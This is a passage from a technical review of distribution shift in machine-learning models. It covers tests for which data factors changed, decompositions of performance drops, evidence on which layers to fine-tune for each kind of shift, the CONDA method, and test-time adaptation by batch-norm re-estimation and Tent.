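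They train classifiers to tell source examples from target examples and use the classifiers' probabilities to estimate each term. To test whether p(x) has changed, they repeatedly shuffle the source and target tags and check how often the shuffled data give as large a divergence as the original data. For p(x|y), they shuffle only within each class. The method assumes that the source and target have the same support, so it has the same problem with the cartoons.

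The pattern of results across the tests matters more than any single result. When Maia Polo and colleagues changed only the class frequencies in a set of small photographs, they detected changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x), but not in p(x|y). Someone who looked only at the p(y|x) test might have concluded that the labels had changed meaning. The table lists the expected pattern for four of the shifts in this report.

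| Shift | p(x) | p(y\|x) | p(y) | p(x\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia becomes more common | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Bird photographs become slightly blurred | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Gulls appear on grass more often | Changes | Same | Same | Changes |
| Sepsis gets a new definition, same patients | Same | Changes | Usually changes | Changes |

Blur and new backgrounds produce the same pattern across these four factors, so even perfect tests of the factors could not separate low-level from concept-level shift. Separating them requires a record of what the images show. People could label the background and other attributes in a sample of target photographs and compare them with the source, class by class. If gulls are on water as often as before but the model's "water background" score has fallen, the encoder is probably at fault. If more of the gulls are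 on grass, the shift is at the concept level.

A test can miss a change that has occurred. Maia Polo and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with digits from the USPS collection and detected a change in p(x) but not in p(y|x). They therefore reweighted the training images, and accuracy improved, which supports the diagnosis. But each test set had only about 310 images, so the test could have missed a small change in p(y|x).

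### Dividing up a drop in performance

A change in the data matters only if it affects the model's errors. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a drop in performance into the part due to changes in p(x) and the part due to changes in p(y|x). The method needs only enough labelled target data to evaluate a model, not to train one.

Let R_source(x) be the model's average loss on input x with source labels, and R_target(x) its average loss with target labels. Both exist only for inputs that occur in both distributions, so Cai and colleagues compare them on a shared distribution, s(x), which is proportional to

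p_source(x) · p_target(x) / (p_source(x) + p_target(x))

This is large only where both distributions are. The rise in loss is then the sum of three terms:

- E_s[R_source] − E_source[R_source], the effect of moving from the source inputs to the shared ones
- E_s[R_target − R_source], the effect of different labels for the shared inputs
- E_target[R_target] − E_s[R_target], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the target ones, including any that are new

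A classifier that separates source inputs from target inputs supplies weights that make either sample resemble s(x), so nobody has to collect data from it. The weights are largest for inputs that could easily have come from the other distribution.

This method was tested on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In each case, the largest part of the drop in performance indicated a different repair.

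| Training data | Target | Accuracy | Main cause of the drop | Repair | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education levels | Maryland | 61% | Changed p(y\|x) | Add education as an input | 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 66% | Inputs rare or absent in training | Collect data from all ages | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | 69% | Changed mix of inputs | Reweight the training data | 80% |

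The researchers had created these shifts themselves, so they knew what the method ought to find. Even so, the diagnosis can save money by identifying when reweighting existing data is enough, as it was in the third case. In the second case, the existing data included no older people to reweight. The method can also use a model's features in place of x. On satellite images, it showed that making source and target features look alike had reduced one part of the drop but enlarged another.

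How much of a drop the method attributes to p(y|x) depends partly on where it makes the comparison. Suppose the source population is 90% young and 10% old, and the target is half and half. The model's error rate for young people is 10% with either set of labels, while for old people it is 30% with source labels and 40% with target labels. Overall error rises 13 points, from 12% to 25%. The method's three terms are 2.1, 2.1 and 8.8 points, so the changed labels account for about a sixth of the rise.

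*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler split, which changes p(x) first and p(y|x) second. This method attributes 8 points to the new age mix and 5, over a third of the total, to the changed labels. Both answers are correct, because they average the same change over different populations. Cai's version gives less weight to old people, who are rare in the source, but it still works when some target inputs have no counterpart there.

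Both averages also hide that the changed labels affect only old people, whose error rate rises by 10 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore searches for subgroups with large losses, and then for the variables that explain them. An expert sets the minimum subgroup size and loss in advance, so that the search ignores differences too small to matter.

### Why hospitals and regions mix the types

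The West Virginia example looks like a change in the link between a person's characteristics and employment. In fact, people in Maryland tend to have more education, which the model did not have as an input. If u is a variable missing from the inputs, then

p(y|x) = Σ_u p(y|x,u) · p(u|x)

and a change in how common each value of u is can change p(y|x), even if p(y|x,u) stays the same. Since education is also related to other characteristics, p(x) and p(y) can change at the same time. Adding u to the inputs turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift, so the type of shift depends partly on what the data include.

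Butler and colleagues argue that hospitals differ in several such ways at once. Patients admitted to hospital are usually sicker than those who visit a general practitioner, partly because doctors choose whom to refer. One clinic may measure body mass index while another relies on what patients report. Definitions and codes also change. COVID-19 had no specific diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Moving a model between hospitals that spring could therefore have changed its patients, measurements and labels at the same time.

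They argue from examples, but Maia Polo and colleagues measured a similar mixture in Brazilian credit data from August 2019 to May 2020. The distribution of people's financial records drifted throughout the period. From February 2020, changes in p(y) and p(y|x) made up a growing share of the total shift. The researchers suspect that banks' relief measures during the pandemic, such as longer payment periods, changed who fell behind on debts.

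Statistical tests can show that several factors have changed without showing why. A team can sometimes separate the causes by testing one at a time while holding the others fixed. For example, if two hospitals scan the same patients on each hospital's machine, any systematic difference between the images comes from the equipment or how staff use it. If doctors at the second hospital relabel records from the first without seeing the original labels, systematic disagreements show that the hospitals assign labels differently.

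## Which part of the model to change for which shift

Suppose a team has found that its X-ray model became less accurate because of a new scanner, not a new group of patients. The team has a hundred labelled images from the new scanner, and the model has millions of weights. The team could fine-tune the whole model on those images, or only the layers that process raw pixels. The case for the smaller change rests on the general claim that a repair should change the stage of the model that failed.

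### The argument for a local repair

Lee and colleagues base this claim on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A photograph of a bird comes about in steps: a species lives in a certain habitat, a bird turns up in a scene, and a camera turns the scene into pixels. According to the principle, none of these steps influences or carries information about the others. A new camera, for example, doesn't change where gulls live. Schölkopf's group made the same assumption about a cause and its effect. If the steps are independent, a single shift should usually change only one of them.

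A classifier reverses the steps that produce an image, working from pixels back to species. Lee and colleagues infer that each step has a matching region in the network, with early layers handling the camera's effects and the last layer turning features into a label. If only the camera has changed, the early layers are the only ones that need tuning. Tuning the other layers on a small sample can make the model worse, because they may fit chance patterns in the sample and lose what they learned from the much larger source data.

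The assumption that a shift changes only one step fits a new camera better than a new hospital, which often brings several changes at once. The assumption that steps match layers is harder to defend. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to handle different steps in different layers, and the match fails in Waterbirds, where the birds' surroundings change but the fault is in the last layer.

The argument therefore works better if it is about which stage of the model fails, regardless of which step in the world has changed. But it is then harder to apply, because a team has to know what the model relies on before it can predict which stage will fail.

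### Repairs in a two-layer network

Lee and colleagues make the argument precise with a small network that predicts a number:

f(x) = v · φ(Bx)

In this formula, φ is a function that replaces every negative number with 0, not the encoder. The matrix B turns the input into features, and v holds the weight of each feature. Assume the network is perfect on the source, so f(x) = y.

Now suppose a corruption replaces every input x with x′ = Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the right answers stay the same. Uniform dimming and Gaussian blur can both take this form. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly:

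v · φ(BA⁻¹x′) = v · φ(BA⁻¹Ax) = v · φ(Bx) = y

Changing v instead may not work. Suppose all the features used to be positive and the corruption reverses the sign of every input value. The features are now all negative, so φ turns them into 0, and the network outputs 0 whatever v is.

If the inputs stay the same but every right answer is multiplied by t, replacing v with tv fixes the network. Changing B instead may fail. For example, if t is −1 and all the weights in v are positive, the right answers become negative, but the network can't output a negative number whatever B is.

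Changing the matching layer can always repair this model. Changing the other layer sometimes can't, but these results don't show that it usually fails. If t is positive, multiplying B or v by t works equally well. In the earlier haze example, moving the final threshold from 0 to 1.5 would have lowered the error to 2.3%, just as rescaling the feature did.

The proof also requires a single matrix A that applies to every input and has an inverse. Pixelation has no inverse, because it averages away detail. *Seq-to-Final* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2024) describes a shift that no single matrix can represent, in which the images of some classes are rotated clockwise and those of other classes anticlockwise. A person would still record the same objects, so this is a low-level shift, but the early layers could undo the right rotation only if they already had the image's class. Ji and colleagues expect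 such shifts to need larger changes to the model.

### Why tuning everything can do harm

If the right repair is in the first layer, tuning all the layers could find it too. Lee and colleagues prove that it can still do worse when target data are scarce. Their example has no φ and only one feature:

f(x) = v (b · x)

Here v is a single number and b is a vector. Half of the target inputs resemble source inputs, and the other half lie in directions absent from the source data. The same rule gives the right answer for all of them. The target sample is large enough to cover the new directions but too small to cover all the old ones.

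Each update to b is a combination of the sample inputs, so b doesn't change in an old direction if no sample input has a component along it. Predictions in that direction stay correct if v is frozen, but they all become 10% too large if tuning moves v from 1 to 1.1.

Tuning both layers almost always changes v. When the updates are small enough, training keeps v² − ‖b‖² constant, so v can stay the same only if b keeps its old length. Fitting the new directions changes parts of b that had random starting values, so b's length would stay the same only by coincidence.

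This holds only if the sample is small. A sample that covered every direction would also correct the old predictions, and Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to work better when target data are plentiful.

### Tests with labelled target images

*Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a medical-image model that adapts only its first few layers, so that it can adjust only to low-level changes. Lee and colleagues were later the first to test systematically whether the best layers to tune depend on the kind of shift. They trained networks on source data, tuned either the whole network or one block of layers on a small labelled target set (usually 400 to 5,000 images), and measured accuracy on other target images.

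The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Flipped labels" is the artificial task in which class 0 becomes class 9 and so on. The untuned figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are probably worst-group accuracies, since they are well below 50% on balanced two-class tasks.

| Target | Untuned | All layers tuned | Best single block | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 (first) | 81.4 |
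| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 (first) | 51.2 |
| Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 (middle) | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 (middle) | 80.6 |
| Flipped labels | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 (last) | 87.7 |
| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 (last) | 88.0 |
| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 (last) | 82.2 |

As the argument implies, tuning the first block worked best for corruptions, a middle block for new subtypes, and the last layer for spurious correlations and flipped labels. But the choice of layers mattered much less than having labelled target data. Tuning the whole network raised accuracy by 12 to 86 points, and tuning only the best block added another 0.4 to 7.9. On Living-17, this extra gain was smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning only the first block was a good choice even with one labelled image per class, but its lead over tuning the whole network shrank as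 the number of images grew.

Finding the best block takes one tuning run per block and a set of held-out target labels. Lee and colleagues also tried two automatic methods that need only one run. The better one, whose results are in the table, computes this ratio for each set of weights θ, where g is the gradient of the loss:

‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

One method gives a higher learning rate to weights whose gradients are large relative to their size, on the theory that these are the parts of the network that need to change. It did at least as well as tuning the whole network, but scored 6.1 points lower than tuning only the best block on flipped labels and 4.0 points lower on CelebA. The other method freezes layers whose gradients vary a lot between examples, and scored only 17.3% on flipped labels.

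Another experiment damaged a network by adding noise to the weights of one block, then tried to repair it by tuning each block in turn. Tuning the damaged block always restored accuracy to about 92%. When the first block was damaged, tuning only the last layer reached 33.7% and tuning the whole network reached 87.8%. When the last layer was damaged, tuning the block before it worked just as well as tuning the last layer itself (92.0%). The results confirm that local damage is best repaired by tuning the damaged block or, sometimes, an adjacent one. They can't show that real shifts cause local damage, because the experiment deliberately damaged only one block at a time.

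### Camelyon17 and FMoW

Natural shifts are a harder test because nobody designed them to affect one stage. In Camelyon17, the task is to find cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, and the target images come from a hospital absent from the training data. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, and its target images are from Africa. Lee and colleagues used a CLIP vision transformer for both, with 100 labelled target images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW, one per class.

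With the SGD optimiser, the results fit the theory. On Camelyon17, which the researchers consider close to a low-level shift, tuning only the embedding (the layer that turns image patches into vectors) gave 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for tuning the whole model. On FMoW, which they consider close to a shift in subtypes, tuning the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for tuning the whole model.

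They then repeated the tests with AdamW, an optimiser that usually suits transformers better, for both source training and tuning. They also tried a larger model on FMoW.

| Layers tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
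| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

On Camelyon17, the untuned AdamW model beat every tuned SGD model, so changing the optimiser helped more than choosing the right layer. Tuning the embedding was still the best choice, but only by 0.2 points over tuning the last layer, which should be a poor choice according to the theory. With the larger model on FMoW, tuning everything was slightly better, though most differences between options were within the variation between runs. Tuning all of the smaller FMoW model lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points, and tuning only its last three blocks was the best option with either optimiser.

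The middle-layer result also holds for a transformer. On Living-17, a CLIP transformer scored 65.6% untuned, 77.3% with everything tuned and 86.1% with only the third of its four blocks tuned. Tuning only the first block gave 75.3%, and tuning only the last layer gave 72.6%.

### Choosing layers without labels

Most deployed models receive no labels, so Lee and colleagues repeated the corruption tests with an unsupervised method called MEMO. It makes altered copies of a test image, averages the model's predictions for them, and adjusts the weights to make the average more confident. The researchers reset the model after each image in some tests and let the changes accumulate in others.

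| | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, accumulated | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 71.7 | 69.7 | 47.8 | 1.8 |
| Early layers, best choice | 69.0 | 75.5 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Without adaptation, accuracy was 67.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.5% on ImageNet-C. When the model was reset after each image, adapting all the layers was best, which does not follow from the argument for local repair. Adapting just the early layers was best only when changes accumulated across images. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from preventing the drift that occurred on ImageNet-C when all the layers were adapted and accuracy fell to 1.8%. The choice of layers still matters, because adapting only the last layer also prevented a collapse but did not improve accuracy.

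Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, adapted one block of a four-block network at a time, using either of two unsupervised loss functions. The best block changed with the shift, as Lee and colleagues would expect, but it also changed with the loss function when the shift and dataset stayed the same. Knowing the kind of shift is therefore not enough to choose the best layers, because the choice also depends on the adaptation method.

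The choice of which block to adapt can greatly affect accuracy. Averaged over a selection of shifts, adapting the best block gave 64.1% accuracy, adapting the worst gave 43.5%, and adapting all four gave 53.6%, hardly better than adapting one at random (53.1%). Sahoo and colleagues selected shifts for which the choice of block made a large difference, so the gaps are usually smaller.

Identifying the best block this way requires target labels. When there are none, Lee and colleagues' gradient ratio is an unreliable substitute. With one of the loss functions, it left the smaller of two networks less accurate than it was without adaptation on two of four datasets. Sahoo and colleagues' own method does better. For each layer, it compares the proposed update with the changes already made. If the two point in similar directions, the update is probably more than noise, so the method applies it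 to the layer where the directions are most similar. If they are not similar in any layer, it skips the update. The method scored 59.4% on the selected shifts.

### The three steps of CONDA

Choi and colleagues apply local repair to concept bottleneck models. Their method, CONDA, uses unlabelled target inputs to adapt a deployed model while keeping its encoder frozen. Each of its three steps addresses one way these models fail: unreliable concept scores, unsuitable weights and missing concepts.

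CONDA needs labels to adapt the model, so it first creates pseudo-labels, which are predictions treated as if they were true. These come from two simple classifiers that use the same encoder but not the concepts. One is a zero-shot classifier, which matches images with phrases as CLIP does, and the other is a linear probe, a single layer trained on source features. For each image, CONDA uses the prediction of the more confident classifier. It then processes the target inputs in batches, keeping its changes from one batch to the next.

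The first step aligns the concept scores by adjusting the concept directions in C. For each class, CONDA has stored the mean and covariance of the source scores. It moves the directions so that each input's scores end up close to the stored scores of its pseudo-labelled class and far from those of the other classes:

minimise the average of ln(D_own / D_other) + λ‖C − C_source‖²

D_own is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the input's own class, and D_other is the average squared distance to the other classes. The last term discourages large changes to the concepts.

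The second step keeps the concepts fixed and refits the label predictor, W and b, to the pseudo-labels. A penalty keeps many of the weights at or near zero so that people can still read the model. The third step adds a few new concepts, typically five, with weights of their own:

f(x) = WCφ(x) + b + W̃C̃φ(x) + b̃

φ is again the encoder, and symbols with a tilde belong to the new concepts. Penalties discourage new concepts that resemble each other or the old ones.

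### CONDA's accuracy gains

Choi and colleagues tested CONDA with concepts taken from a general concept bank, learned to maximise accuracy, or listed by GPT-3. The table shows target accuracy, averaged over classes, before and after adaptation.

| Target | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Concept bank | Learned concepts | GPT-3 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 | 81.2 → 84.6 |
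| CIFAR-100-C | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 54.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 | 46.2 → 62.7 |
| MetaShift | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 | 83.7 → 93.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 93.2 |

CONDA's gains are large on Waterbirds and MetaShift, but the adapted models score within two points of the zero-shot classifier, which needed no adaptation. Nearly every adapted score in the table is within about three points of the better of the two classifiers that supply the pseudo-labels. CONDA seems mainly to train the concept model to copy those classifiers.

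That can still be worthwhile, because the resulting model has readable concepts and roughly the same accuracy. The confidence rule for combining the two classifiers also seems to work, since the zero-shot classifier is better on Waterbirds and MetaShift and the linear probe is better on the other datasets. But a team that cares only about accuracy could use the pseudo-labels directly.

Copying also explains the losses, as Choi and colleagues say. The learned-concept models were more accurate than both classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Camelyon17, and adaptation made them worse on all three. Without labels, a team can't be sure whether its model is more accurate than the source of its pseudo-labels, so it's worth labelling a small sample before adapting.

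Better pseudo-labels help. A more elaborate method, which compares predictions across slightly altered images, raised the concept-bank result from 84.4% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 60.7% to 62.8% on Waterbirds. With true labels instead, CONDA reached 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on CIFAR-100-C. These last two figures are a poor guide to what better pseudo-labels could achieve on new images, because CONDA predicts each batch after fitting that batch's labels. For comparison, the same kind of model scored only 66.0% on clean CIFAR-100 images.

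The low-level results are for mild corruption. Choi and colleagues used severity 2 of 5 because at severity 5 the foundation model was too inaccurate to provide useful pseudo-labels. When they added the strongest noise to MetaShift's target images, a concept-bank model's score fell from 89.0% without adaptation to 62.0% after the alignment step alone and to 71.3% after refitting the label predictor alone.

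The choice of encoder can also matter more than the adaptation. With an encoder trained on chest X-rays instead of a broad range of medical images, the concept-bank model scored 67.4% on Camelyon17 before adaptation and 67.6% after.

### How Choi and colleagues built the Waterbirds target

The concept-bank model's 32.0% on Waterbirds is well below the 50% that guessing would give because of how Choi and colleagues designed the test. They replaced the usual balanced test set with one that puts every source bird on its usual background and every target bird on the wrong one. A model that followed only the background would score 100% in the source and 0% in the target, so a score of 32.0% means the background still decides most of the answers.

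The gain of almost 29 points is the largest in the table, but it starts from this unusually low base. After adaptation, the model is only 11 points better than guessing.

Adapting to the flipped target also teaches the model to rely on the wrong features. Before adaptation, land-related concepts counted towards "landbird". Afterwards, some of them counted towards "waterbird", which Choi and colleagues present as a successful adjustment to the new correlations. The adapted model is accurate as long as every waterbird is on land, but it would fail again once the birds returned to their usual habitats. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups avoids this because the background doesn't predict the label in balanced data.

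The third step more usefully added five new concepts. An automatic labelling tool identified three of them as feathers, wings and beak, and the original concept bank had no concepts for bird parts. However, the step had only a small effect on accuracy in the two tests that isolated it, 0.6 points on MetaShift and 0.4 on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

### Which step helps with which shift

Choi and colleagues ran each step separately to see which one caused the gains. On the corrupted images and Camelyon17, aligning the concept scores produced most of the gains, and doing only that worked better than running all three steps. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, alignment had little effect, while refitting the label predictor alone did about as well as the full method or better. They see this as consistent with Lee and colleagues' results if the concepts are treated as the first layer of a two-layer classifier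 and the label predictor as the second.

The definitions of the shifts suggest a simpler explanation. Alignment pushes each class toward the same concept scores it had in the source. This is the right goal for a low-level shift, but in a concept-level shift the attributes themselves have changed. A gull on grass should get a high "grass" score, and aligning it with source gulls makes that score wrong. When Choi and colleagues ran alignment alone on Waterbirds and let the concepts move freely, accuracy on the worse class fell almost to zero.

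The results give less clear support for repairing the stage that failed. Corruption damages features inside the encoder, which CONDA never changes, so even its first step acts after the damage has occurred. The two steps also use different loss functions and change different matrices. Since the model's output depends on W and C only through the product WC, a change to C can usually have the same effect as a change to W, provided there are more concepts than classes and the concept directions may have any length. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of where the change was made from the effect of the loss function used to make it.

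There is also some doubt about which model it used. The concepts were learned according to the text, but came from the concept bank according to the figure's caption. The caption is more likely to be right, because the full method lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for learned concepts.

Moving the concept directions can also make the explanation misleading, even if the class is right, because a "stripes" direction that moves far enough no longer measures stripes. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, 2025) argues that adaptation has to keep the concept predictions faithful. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies a mask to the concept scores, amplifying useful concepts that respond too weakly on new data and suppressing those that respond wrongly. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* instead presents a model designed to keep its concept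 representations within their training range on unfamiliar inputs, so that human corrections still work.

### Robot models and other later tests

The broadest recent support for local repair comes from robotics. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They tuned one region of each model at a time and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. Changes in tint, contrast and noise mostly required changes to the vision encoder, while reworded instructions mostly required changes to the language part. Unfamiliar objects affected both the vision encoder and the part that produces movements. The region that moved most for each shift was the same in all five models and on both benchmarks.

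Rewording an instruction is a low-level shift in text, just as noise is in an image, but it is repaired by changing the language part of the model. The part to change for a low-level shift is the one that processes the affected kind of input, so the layers aren't the same in every model.

Syed and colleagues acknowledge that weight movement is an imperfect measure, because a large region can compensate for errors that began elsewhere. But their tests on a real robot support the same conclusion. With reworded instructions, the robot succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts without tuning and in 22 after the whole model was tuned. Their method uses ten unlabelled observations to estimate how much each region needs to change, then allocates the trainable weights to match. It achieved 21 successes while training 0.04% as many weights as full tuning did. Spreading a similar number of trainable weights evenly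 over the model gave 7.

When all the shifts occurred together, repairing only one region worked poorly. For the largest model, putting all the trainable weights into the region that mattered most gave a 56.1% success rate in simulation. Spreading them evenly gave 62.4%, and dividing them by estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% from tuning everything. This fits the argument, since a combined shift breaks several stages, but deployed models often face combined shifts. A shift's name can also be a poor guide to which region to change. In simulation, clutter around the target object mainly affected the part that produces movements. On the real robot, where objects blocked the camera's view of the target, no region stood out and no division of the weights was clearly best.

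Some shifts seem to need changes throughout the network. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies how networks that approximate solutions to physical equations adapt to new shapes. Tuning only the normalisation layers and the final layer was no better than training from scratch, and was worse in three of four comparisons. Tuning the whole network gave the lowest error. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) finds that when CLIP models adapt without labels, updating the normalisation layers works well for corruptions but is less competitive for natural shifts and fine-grained classification.

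Small differences between layers may be chance. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reports an attempt to correct a network's errors on an ordinary test set by tuning selected layers. One selection first seemed to correct a net 22 errors, but it corrected only 9 when the experiment was repeated under a standard procedure. All 35 possible selections then changed accuracy by about 0.2 points or less. This is a reason to distrust gaps as small as the 0.4 points on Living-17, although the experiment did not test distribution shift.

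A team may not need to change the damaged layers if an earlier layer still has good features. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis, 2025) shows that classifiers trained on the outputs of intermediate layers often handle shifts much better than classifiers trained on the last layer's features. Without any target data, they did nearly as well in many cases as a last-layer classifier retrained on a few target examples. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a vision transformer. The final layers gave the best features for datasets close to the model's training data, but intermediate layers became more useful as the shift grew. After the whole model was fine-tuned on the new data, the final layers were best again.

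## Adapting from unlabelled data at test time

Most of the repairs in the previous section used labelled target data, which a team often lacks when a shift begins. Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives, as CONDA does. Two older methods change only a network's normalisation layers, and a lot of later research builds on them. Unlabelled inputs don't include the right answers, so each method has to assume something about the shift and can make the model worse when the assumption is false.

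### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

A batch-normalisation layer transforms each feature value x like this:

x′ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation recorded during training, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. In a convolutional network, each detector scans the whole image for a pattern and produces a value at every position. These values form a channel and share the same μ and σ.

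To adapt the network, a team runs a batch of unlabelled target images through it. At each normalisation layer, the network computes every channel's mean and standard deviation over all images and positions in the batch, and uses these instead of the values recorded during training. The learned weights stay the same, so the method needs no labels or further training.

Benz and colleagues assumed that a corruption stays the same for a short period, as fog on a road usually does. Re-estimating the batch normalization statistics from 32 images helped an ordinary ResNet-50. It also helped a ResNet-50 already trained to resist corruption, raising its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 63.3%.

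Re-estimation exactly undoes a shift that turns every value x in a channel into ax + b, with the same positive a and the same b for every image and position. The earlier haze example meets this condition. The method also needs the images' content to stay broadly the same, because it reverses any change in a channel's mean or variance, including changes caused by different content.

### How re-estimation can do harm

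In 2020, two research groups reported record scores on ImageNet-C with this method, and one recommended using it in every robustness evaluation. Burns and Steinhardt then tested it on other shifts, including ImageNetV2 and a black-border test. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. In the black-border test, a black frame covers three-quarters of each image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

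| Test images | Original model | After re-estimation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| Repainted ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with black borders | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| TinyImageNet with black borders | 22.6 | 11.8 |

Re-estimating the statistics lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2 because the network's recorded statistics came from randomly altered training images, such as crops, while the new ones came from unaltered images. When Burns and Steinhardt altered the target images in the same way before computing the statistics, accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 63.8%, slightly above the original. Re-estimation therefore helps little on that shift, but it need not reduce accuracy. The same alterations, though, reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%.

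The black borders do more serious harm because they affect only some positions. Suppose a channel has two positions, the centre and the edge. The centre value averages 2 for land birds and 6 for waterbirds, and the model predicts "waterbird" when it is above 4. The edge value averages 4 for both classes, so the mean over both positions is 4. A black border sets the edge value to 0, which doesn't affect the model's decision but lowers the overall mean to 2. Restoring the old mean adds 2 to every value, which moves the centre value of a typical land bird from 2 to the threshold of 4, and the model misclassifies half of the land birds.

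A change in class frequencies can also mislead the method. Burns and Steinhardt show this with the earlier one-feature classifier, whose threshold is 0 and whose class means are −2 (negative) and +2 (positive). In the source the classes are equally common, so the overall mean is 0. In the target, 7/8 of the inputs are negative, and the mean becomes

(7/8)(−2) + (1/8)(+2) = −1.5

The original model still has an error of 2.3%, because neither class has moved. But re-estimation adds 1.5 to every value to bring the mean back to 0. This centres the negative class at −0.5 and the positive class at 3.5, so the model misclassifies 30.9% of negative inputs and almost no positive ones. The overall error is (7/8)(30.9%), or about 27%. Correcting the variance as well makes no difference, because rescaling values around 0 doesn't change their signs.

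The same thing happened with real images. When Burns and Steinhardt re-estimated the statistics on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from a single class, accuracy fell below 50%. Accuracy stayed high when they kept the original statistics in the last 16 of the 37 normalisation layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which most classes share, so their statistics depend less on which classes are present.

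### Tent

Tent adds a training step to re-estimation. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed adjusting a model so that its predictions on target inputs become more confident. They measured confidence by entropy:

H = −Σₖ P(class k) · ln P(class k)

Entropy is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. For each batch, Tent does the following:

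1. It computes new normalisation statistics from the batch, layer by layer, and makes its predictions.
2. It averages the entropy of those predictions.
3. It calculates how the average would change with each γ and β in the normalisation layers.
4. It moves every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy. The next batch passes through the updated network.

Tent updates only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights, and this restriction was important for stability. When Tent was allowed to change every weight, it never beat the unadapted model. When it was allowed to change only the last layer, accuracy improved at first and then declined.

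Tent assumes that a model's confident predictions are mostly right, so that making an uncertain prediction more confident usually pushes it towards the correct class. This held for the corruptions tested. On ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with re-estimation alone and 44.0% with Tent. But Tent did not improve accuracy on ImageNetV2. Making predictions more confident also doesn't help when most of them are wrong. A model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers started with an error of 71.3%, and Tent raised it to 79.8%.

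Tent can also make a model rely more on a spurious correlation. In the earlier bird example, the model gives the background score more weight than the body score and is less confident when the two disagree. These less confident predictions contribute most of the average entropy, so if Tent can adjust the scale of each score, it can lower the entropy by shrinking the body score and enlarging the background score. The model becomes more confident, but its accuracy in the target stays at 50%.

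### A controlled comparison on CLIP

Dozens of later methods adapt CLIP, and the papers often use different settings. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 of these methods in one benchmark, TTABC. The methods fall into three families. Some update weights, such as those of the normalisation layers. Others keep the weights fixed and store evidence from earlier inputs, such as image features or estimated class frequencies. The rest use only the current input, for example by taking a vote over altered copies of it.

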